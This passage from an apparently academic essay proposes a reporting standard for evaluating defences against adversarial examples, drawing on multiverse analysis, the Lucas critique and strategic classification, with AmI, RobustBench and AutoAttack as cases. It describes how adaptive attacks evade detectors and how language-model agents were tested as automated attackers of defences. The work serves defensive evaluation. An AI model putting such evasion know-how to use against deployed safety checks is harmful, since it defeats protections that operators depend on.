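| PGD | 8/255 for any one pixel value | 57.2% |
| APGD | 8/255 for any one pixel value | 57.5% |
| AutoAttack with refinement | 8/255 for any one pixel value | 57.1% |
| C&W | 3.0 for the overall change | 95.6% |

A specification curve for the first three attacks would be almost flat. Vashagh and Razavi-Far take the agreement as a sign that their network learned something common to different attacks with this limit, and they may be right. But Simonsohn and colleagues would probably call some of these options redundant, and three attacks that agree this closely provide little more information than one.

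The C&W result doesn't refute a claim about the first limit, because it belongs to a different threat model. The overall change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an overall change of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 lets the attacker change the image considerably more. Image size may also explain an odd result on STL-10, where only 37.6% of the C&W images got past. STL-10 photographs are larger, so the same 3.0 spread over more pixels allows less change to each.

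Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four standard detectors by targeting each one's own score, and between 97% and 100% of the altered images evaded detection. On CIFAR-10, all four detectors had an AUC of about 3% or less, where guessing gives 50%, so they nearly always scored the altered images as more normal than the clean ones. There are no matching figures for attacks that ignored these detectors, so the drop in detection caused by adapting the attack is unknown.

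### What the record can't show

These studies don't show what share of all defences would fail. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective, but their search found 1,652 papers that might describe a defence. Researchers may also prefer to test defences that look breakable, which would make defences seem to fail more often than they do. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their thirteen defences before they knew the results and reporting on every one.

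There is also reason to think that many failures never come to light. Carlini and colleagues note that academics rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing. Often researchers can't attack a defence because they can't run its code. When Carlini's team collected 211 varied defences with public code, they could run those from only 46 papers, and the most common obstacles included outdated software libraries and missing instructions. They stress that this doesn't make the other papers wrong. Still, a full record of library versions would help the next attacker run a defence, even if the results never varied between platforms.

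### Do social scientists face anything similar?

It would be easy to conclude that social science has no counterpart to the adaptive attacker. That goes too far, since social scientists have long studied people who respond to rules and measurements. The table compares six candidates on three features of an attack:

| Candidate | Someone responds to the published rule or result | The response changes the data | One failure refutes the claim |
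|---|---|---|---|
| Author who p-hacks | No | No | No |
| Critic who publishes later | Yes | No | No |
| Extreme bounds analysis | No | No | Yes |
| Lucas critique | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goodhart's law | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strategic classification | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| *Adaptive attacker* | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An author who p-hacks tries one specification after another until a result is significant. An attacker also searches for an extreme result and stops on finding one, but the p-hacker searches over ways to analyse existing data, which are the choices that a multiverse analysis lists. The p-hacker's counterpart in security is the defender, for example one who secretly tunes β to each attack, as Ma and Ye allege. Multiverse analysis therefore transfers well to the defender's choices.

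Critics are more like attackers because they look for a weak point in a finished analysis, as in each of the four letters about the hurricane paper. But a critic has to persuade readers that the alternative analysis is reasonable, and readers can decide that one contrary specification out of 1,728 doesn't matter much. An attacker doesn't have to justify anything and succeeds if the photograph gets past the defence.

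Extreme bounds analysis combines results in the right way for security, since Leamer's test in effect takes the minimum over a list of regressions. The résumé finding fails the test because of five specifications out of 90, a standard many economists would find too strict. But five successful attacks out of 90 would be ample reason to call a detector insecure. The test is still too lenient for security, because it covers only the regressions on the list and nobody changes the data in response.

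The economist Robert Lucas described such a response in 1976. He argued that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Suppose unemployment has tended to be low when inflation was high, and a government raises inflation to create jobs. Once firms and workers expect the higher inflation, they build it into prices and wages, and the relationship weakens. An economist could run thousands of specifications on the old data, find the same relationship in all of them, and still give the government bad advice. Re-testing old adversarial examples on a new configuration fails for much the same reason. The response of firms and workers is easier to predict than an attacker's, though, because they want good prices and wages and aren't trying to prove the economist wrong.

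Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. It applies to defenders too. If conferences accepted any defence that passed a fixed list of attacks, researchers would have a reason to design defences to pass the list, and passing would gradually come to mean less. But we can't tell from the law how far a measure will deteriorate, and a weakened measure may still be useful.

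Strategic classification is the closest of the six. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced it in 2016, in work that draws on both computer science and economics. A lender, for example, publishes a rule $f$ for scoring loan applications, and each applicant then decides what to change. An applicant whose true details are $x$ submits

$$x'=\arg\max_z\,\big[f(z)-\text{cost}(x,z)\big],$$

which is the version with the best score after subtracting the cost of the changes. If changes up to some limit are free and larger ones are impossibly expensive, the applicant becomes an attacker with a perturbation bound, and the mathematics is nearly the same as for adversarial examples.

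The lender's aims differ from a security engineer's. The lender welcomes some changes, because an applicant who pays off a debt to improve the score really has become a better risk. Lenders also care mainly about average losses and can tolerate a few applicants who cheat. Even so, a multiverse analysis would have the same limitation for the lender as for the engineer. Running 64 specifications on last year's applications would show how much the scores depend on the analyst's choices, but not how applicants would respond to the 64 rules, because those applicants filled in their forms before seeing any of them.

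## What a reporting standard could require

A multiverse analysis can cover a defender's choices, such as β or the platform, but someone still has to attack each version of the defence, so a reporting standard would have to require both the analysis and the attacks. Researchers have already tried multiverse analysis on other machine learning problems, and existing rules for testing robustness cover attacks.

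### Precedents in machine learning

Bell and Kampman proposed, in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021), that researchers report results for all reasonable hyperparameter choices. Many hyperparameters can take any value in a range, so nobody can run them all. A year later, Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*, estimated the full set of results from a sample of runs:

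1. Choose a range for each setting and a result to measure, and run a first batch of configurations spread evenly over the ranges.
2. Fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the result for configurations nobody has run and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Run a new batch where it should reduce the total uncertainty most.
4. Refit the surrogate and repeat until the evidence is clear.

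A hyperparameter search would instead spend most of its runs near the best result found so far.

Bell and colleagues tried the method on a dispute about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. One group had reported that an older optimiser, SGD with momentum, beat the popular Adam. Others found that Adam caught up if they also tuned ε, a tiny number that keeps its calculations stable. Bell and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 in three batches of 32 configurations, varying ε and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment.

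SGD did better at middling learning rates and Adam at low ones. Adam also seemed to do better at very high rates, but the surrogate was less certain there. To measure how much each setting mattered, they estimated its main effect, the share of the variation in the result $Y$ that the setting $X_i$ explains by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}.$$

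The main effect was 0.990 for the learning rate and −0.004 for ε. A share of variance can't be negative, so the second figure is zero plus estimation error. The first depends on the range tested, which was ten-thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 1. Over a range where SGD always performed better, the learning rate might have explained much less.

Main effects can also miss settings that matter only in combination. In this invented example, a face recogniser needs a different colour order in each framework:

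| | Blue, green, red | Red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Caffe** | 95% correct | 20% correct |
| **PyTorch** | 20% correct | 95% correct |

Both frameworks average 57.5%, and so do both colour orders, so each main effect is zero even though the two choices together fully determine the result. Bell and colleagues found a milder case in a second study, on the learning rate and the batch size (the number of images a network processes before each update to its weights). The main effects were only 0.03 and 0.02, but the figures rose to 0.19 and 0.15 when they included combinations with other settings.

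That study also lost 124 of its 224 runs, nine because they failed to converge and 115 because they didn't reach the required accuracy on the training data. In *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, at least one statistical model failed to fit in about a third of the 3,072 universes. A standard should therefore require authors to count and explain failed runs, since they could otherwise omit an inconvenient configuration by dismissing it as a technical problem.

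Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, ran every combination of their options. They trained models to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, and measured whether the error rates differed by race. Their score is the largest gap between any two groups $g$ and $h$ in the true positive rate or the false positive rate:

$$\max_{g,h}\;\max\big(|\text{TPR}_g-\text{TPR}_h|,\;|\text{FPR}_g-\text{FPR}_h|\big).$$

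This measure runs from 0, which is perfectly fair, to 1, which is as unfair as possible. Nine design decisions gave 61,440 universes, and their scores covered the whole range. About 77% of the variation came from how the data were split into training and test sets, where the cutoff between a yes and a no was placed, and the interaction between these two decisions.

Their second experiment is closer to evaluating a detector, because they kept each model fixed and changed only how they tested it. They scored every model in 28 ways, varying which people they included and how they grouped them. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 0.9. Someone could therefore make an unfair model look fair by choosing a convenient test, which Simson and colleagues call fairness hacking.

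However, the 28 tests don't all measure the same thing. For one model with a typical amount of variation, the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.48 when the test compared the white majority with everyone else, and from 0.33 to 1.00 when it compared all the groups separately. Some groups were tiny, and the smallest made up about 0.01% of the training data. A few people in such a group can push the largest gap close to 1, so small group sizes may explain part of the spread.

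*Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) applies the method to computational social science, including a case where the choice of model and the rate of failed runs affected the results. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) applies it by varying the settings of a language model that grades other models' answers.

Nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of a defence against adversarial examples. The nearest work may be *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model. It lists sensitivity to hyperparameters as an open problem, but its experiments used each defence's default settings. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reports that cheap, low-precision hardware can make networks more robust to attack without reducing their accuracy. If so, hardware belongs on the list of choices because it can affect robustness, not only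 because it can cause occasional rounding errors.

### What robustness evaluation already requires

The best-known advice is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues. They recommend that authors state a precise threat model, adapt their attacks to the defence, describe every attack with its hyperparameters, and release their code and trained models. For a defence that can reject inputs, they recommend an ROC curve. Such a curve for AmI would have shown the effect of β if someone had recognised β as a kind of threshold, but the guidelines appeared a few months after the AmI paper.

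Croce and colleagues run RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, and fix many choices instead of asking authors to disclose them. They set the datasets and perturbation bounds, and run AutoAttack's four attacks on each classifier themselves. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation procedure on each input, because these features often hinder standard attacks without making a classifier much more robust. Outsiders may submit stronger attacks, and the ranking shows the lowest accuracy to which anyone has reduced each classifier.

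A fixed set of attacks can still give too high a figure for a classifier that meets these conditions. k-Winners-Take-All had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and restarting one of its four attacks 30 times reduced it to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack left a version of the same defence with 0.16% accuracy. Croce and colleagues had noticed that an attack without gradients did better than the attacks that use them, which is a warning sign in the 2019 guidelines. They have since added an automatic warning for such cases.

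They also found that different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed a network's accuracy on 5,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs by up to 0.16 percentage points, or eight photographs. They suspected small differences in resizing and required one version of each library. Pinning versions makes results easier to compare but hides how much those results depend on the version. If Tao and colleagues had pinned AmI to one version of Caffe, others could have repeated the test more easily, but nobody would have learned how AmI behaves in PyTorch.

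*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes CleverHans, a library of standard attack implementations. Standard code is useful because a defence may show high accuracy under attack only because the attack was badly programmed. Users should report the library's version and the attacks and settings they used. The developers raise the first part of the version number whenever a bug fix changes benchmark results, so users should compare results only if that part matches. For example, results from version 2.1.0 are comparable with those from 2.0.0 but not with those from 3.0.0.

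Authors who submit to NeurIPS, where Tao and colleagues presented AmI, must also complete a checklist. In the 2025 version, they state whether the paper gives the hyperparameters and how they chose them, whether it has error bars and what these cover, and what hardware they used. Any released code should come with the exact commands and software environment. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason.

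| Rules | What authors disclose | What stays fixed | What somebody varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 guidelines | Threat model, attack settings | Nothing | Attacks, a detector's threshold |
| RobustBench | Network design, extra training data | Threat model, test images, standard attacks, library versions | Attacks, if outsiders submit them |
| CleverHans | Library version, attacks, attack settings, data preparation | Nothing | Nothing |
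| NeurIPS checklist | Hyperparameters, hardware, software environment | Nothing | Often the seed, for error bars |

Under all four, a paper could meet every requirement with results from a single platform.

### A combined report

A standard could keep these rules and add the missing variation. Authors would do four things:

1. Before testing, fix the threat model, including how many times an attacker may try, and the rule for choosing the defence's settings.
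2. Repeat the tests with different platforms, random seeds and samples of data, and show the spread.
3. Show both error rates over the whole range of settings.
4. For each configuration and platform, make the attack again from scratch and report the worst result.

The rule for choosing settings matters more than the settings. For AmI, the rule might be "use the highest β that flags at least 5% of 500 harmless photographs". Another group could apply this rule in PyTorch and get a different β. Comparing the two versions at roughly the same false positive rate would be fairer than comparing them at β = 60, where one might be stricter.

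Let $c$ be a configuration, $e$ an environment (a platform, a seed and a sample of $n$ photographs) and $L$ the list of attacks. Let $d_i(a,c,e)$ equal 1 if the defence withstands attack $a$ on photograph $i$ and 0 if the attack gets through. The worst-case result is

$$W(c,e)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in L} d_i(a,c,e).$$

A photograph therefore counts as safe only if every attack on it fails. Suppose that, out of 100 photographs, one attack succeeds only on photographs 1 to 5 and another only on photographs 6 to 10. The defence stops each attack on 95% of the photographs, but $W$ is 90% because an attacker can choose the attack that works on each photograph. AutoAttack also works this way, running each attack only on the images that survived the previous ones.

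Authors would report $W$ and the false positive rate for every configuration, with the range over environments. An average over seeds is reasonable because an attacker usually can't choose the defender's seed. But if a company runs its detector on several kinds of phone, an attacker can pick the kind on which the detector is weakest, so an average over platforms may not be reasonable.

Few evaluations meet even part of this standard. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most tests of agent security use a fixed attack and report the share of attacks stopped but not the false positive rate. The survey gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but is impractical because it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

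### The report filled in for AmI

For AmI, the first part would look like this, with a question mark for anything unknown:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Not stated |
| Limit on the change | Not stated in the paper; 0.01 per pixel, as the designers later told Carlini |
| Attempts allowed | ? |
| Rule for choosing β and ε | Based on 100 harmless photographs |
| Framework | Caffe |
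| Operating system and library versions | ? |

The second part would give the results, with separate rows for each team because the teams seem to have ended up with different detectors.

| Configuration | Run by | False positive rate | Worst detection rate, one attempt | Detection rate with retries | Range over seeds and samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 60, Caffe | Tao and colleagues | 9.9% | 85% | ? | ? |
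| β = 60, Caffe | Carlini | ? | ? | 0% | ? |
| β = 60, Caffe | Ma and Ye | ? | 19% | ? | ? |
| β = 5, Caffe | Ma and Ye | ? | 100% (one attack) | ? | ? |
| β unknown, PyTorch | Ma and Ye | ? | ? | ? | ? |

Fifteen of the 20 result cells are empty. The 85% and 19% are the lowest rates for any single attack. The published figures don't show which photographs each attack succeeded on, so $W$ could be lower than these rates.

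An operator would need both a false positive rate and a detection rate against an attacker who retries, but no row in the table has both. The 100% at β = 5 would look like the best result to a reader who overlooked the empty cell beside it. At that setting, Ma and Ye's detector flagged 92% of the images that had failed to fool the face recogniser.

### What the runs would cost

The grid of 504 specifications combines 42 pairs of β and platform with twelve attack settings. Testing it with saved images would take about 74,000 passes through a network. With new images for every pair, and 100 photographs per attack setting, someone would have to make

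$$42\times12\times100=50{,}400$$

adversarial examples. Suppose each takes 100 steps, and each step requires a forward and a backward pass through both of AmI's networks. The total is then about 20 million passes, some 270 times as many as with saved images. At a hundredth of a second per pass, this would take 56 hours on one graphics card. Allowing 25 attempts per photograph could raise it to 1,400 hours.

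Published timings suggest a similar cost. Croce and colleagues needed 1.6 to 15.1 hours per model to run AutoAttack on one card, so 42 runs would take 67 to 634 hours. Bell and colleagues' whole project used 1,138 hours and cost about $775, or 68 cents an hour. At that rate, the 42 runs would cost about $46 to $430. Different hardware and larger networks would change these figures, but the computation would probably still cost less than the work of getting AmI to run on six platforms.

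Authors could also run fewer combinations:

| Plan | Pairs of β and platform | Hours, one attempt per photograph | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 42 | 56 | Failures at values of β outside the grid |
| Four values of β on every platform, with a surrogate for the rest | 24 | 32 | A sudden drop between the values tested |
| All values of β on one platform, β = 60 on the others | 12 | 16 | A failure at another β on another platform |
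| Random sample | 10 | 13 | Any single bad pair, with a probability of 76% |

Simson and colleagues repeatedly drew a random 1% of their universes, about 614 at a time, and used each sample to estimate how important each decision was. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.996 with those from the full set, mainly because the samples correctly identified the few decisions that mattered most. The ranking of all the decisions and their combinations was much less accurate, with a correlation of 0.529, which rose to 0.937 when the sample was increased to 20%.

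A small sample is therefore a good way to find out whether β or the platform matters more, but it can easily miss the worst case. If exactly one of the 42 pairs lets every attack through, a random sample of ten pairs will miss it about 76% of the time.

A surrogate has a similar limitation. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) warns that estimates of a decision's importance can be wrong if the surrogate fits the multiverse badly. A surrogate should work well for β, since detection probably changes smoothly with β, but it can't predict results on a platform that nobody has tried. To understand the defender's settings, researchers should choose the next run where the surrogate is most uncertain, as Bell and colleagues did, but to find the strongest attack, they should choose it where they expect the defence to do worst.

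### Attacks by AI agents

An adaptive attack requires someone who understands the defence, as well as computation. Carlini and colleagues tested whether agents built from language models could do this work on 75 defences, 51 of them from real research code. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At those prices, an agent could attack all 42 pairs of β and platform for $21 to $157.

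The agents often failed. An attack counted as successful if it reduced a defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent succeeded against 21% of the real defences. In the July version, Carlini and colleagues reported 30% for an agent running Claude Opus 4 and 37% for several agents combined. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated framework. An agent of that time might have had similar trouble with AmI's Caffe code.

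*Claudini* (2026) argues that automated adaptive attacks should now be the minimum standard for evaluating defences for language models.

The price of attacking each configuration is therefore probably no longer a good reason to skip it. Interpreting a failed attack is harder. Suppose 90% of new defences have a weakness, and an agent finds 40% of these weaknesses. If it finds nothing in a particular defence, the probability that the defence has a weakness falls only from 90% to

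$$\frac{0.9\times0.6}{0.9\times0.6+0.1}\approx 84\%.$$

If an agent finds 95% of weaknesses, the same failure would lower the probability to 31%. Authors should therefore report how often their agent succeeds on defences with known weaknesses. They could also test it on a weakened copy of the new defence, because an agent that can't break the copy has probably got stuck on the code.

### Objections to a mandate

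**Authors could pad the list.** Weak attacks can't improve the worst result, so a standard based on $W$ removes the incentive to add them. Padding the list of configurations would still work, for instance with dozens of values of β between 50 and 70. To prevent this, a standard could require authors to keep lowering β until AmI flagged, say, half of all harmless photographs. Defining the range by its effect would reveal the trade-off regardless of β's units.

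Poor options can also get onto a list by accident. Of the 1,857 options that AI agents proposed for Gao and Xiao, other agents rated only 952 valid and 624 questionable. An independent person or agent should therefore check the list before seeing any results. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) did this for 324 papers, using an agent that finalised each list before any agent estimated an alternative. The agents also weren't allowed to read published criticism of the paper they were analysing. A security standard could adopt the same early check, but it should let whoever chooses the attacks read all the available criticism of the defence, as a real attacker would.

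Requiring authors to report the worst result would reward weak attacks, because those who attack their own defence less thoroughly would get a better score. Requiring a minimum amount of computation would help a little, but authors could still use it badly. It would be better to have somebody else attack the defence. A conference could arrange this for the few papers it highlights, such as AmI, which received a spotlight.

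**A large grid could give false assurance.** Five hundred high detection rates look more convincing than twelve, even if every attack shares the same flaw. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects. *Making Uncertainty Visible* advises researchers against taking the method to extremes or treating it as protection against reasonable criticism. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* calls AutoAttack, a standard attack package, insufficient and urges authors to try as hard as they can to cover every attack strategy.

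A standard can reduce this risk by controlling what goes in the abstract. Authors would give the worst result there, the false positive rate, and a sentence on how they adapted the attack. They would put the number of specifications in an appendix. Readers might still mistake the worst result found for the worst possible one.

The estimates for AmI suggest that many small groups could afford to meet the standard, but testing a defence for a large model might cost hundreds of times as much. Simson and colleagues suggest several levels of effort, from thinking through the choices, to testing one fixed model in several ways, to running a sample of the multiverse or all of it. A conference could also match the requirement to the claim. Authors who claim only that AmI works in Caffe at β = 60 would attack that configuration thoroughly and say that they tested no other. Authors who claim that the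 method works in general would have to test more configurations. Shared tools, such as Meyers's software for setting up and repeating large experiments, would also help.

**Releasing code might do more good than a multiverse report.** Because Tao and colleagues had published their code, Carlini was able to defeat AmI within months, and Ma and Ye were able to test it years later, without such a report. But volunteers can't be relied on to test released code. Croce and colleagues describe an earlier website, RobustML, that depended entirely on outsiders to test published defences, and say that too few did.

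The two requirements support each other, because outsiders need to know the threat model, settings and library versions before they can test a defence properly. If a conference could impose only one, working code would be the better choice, since others could then run the missing configurations themselves. The next priority should be an independent run of the published configuration.
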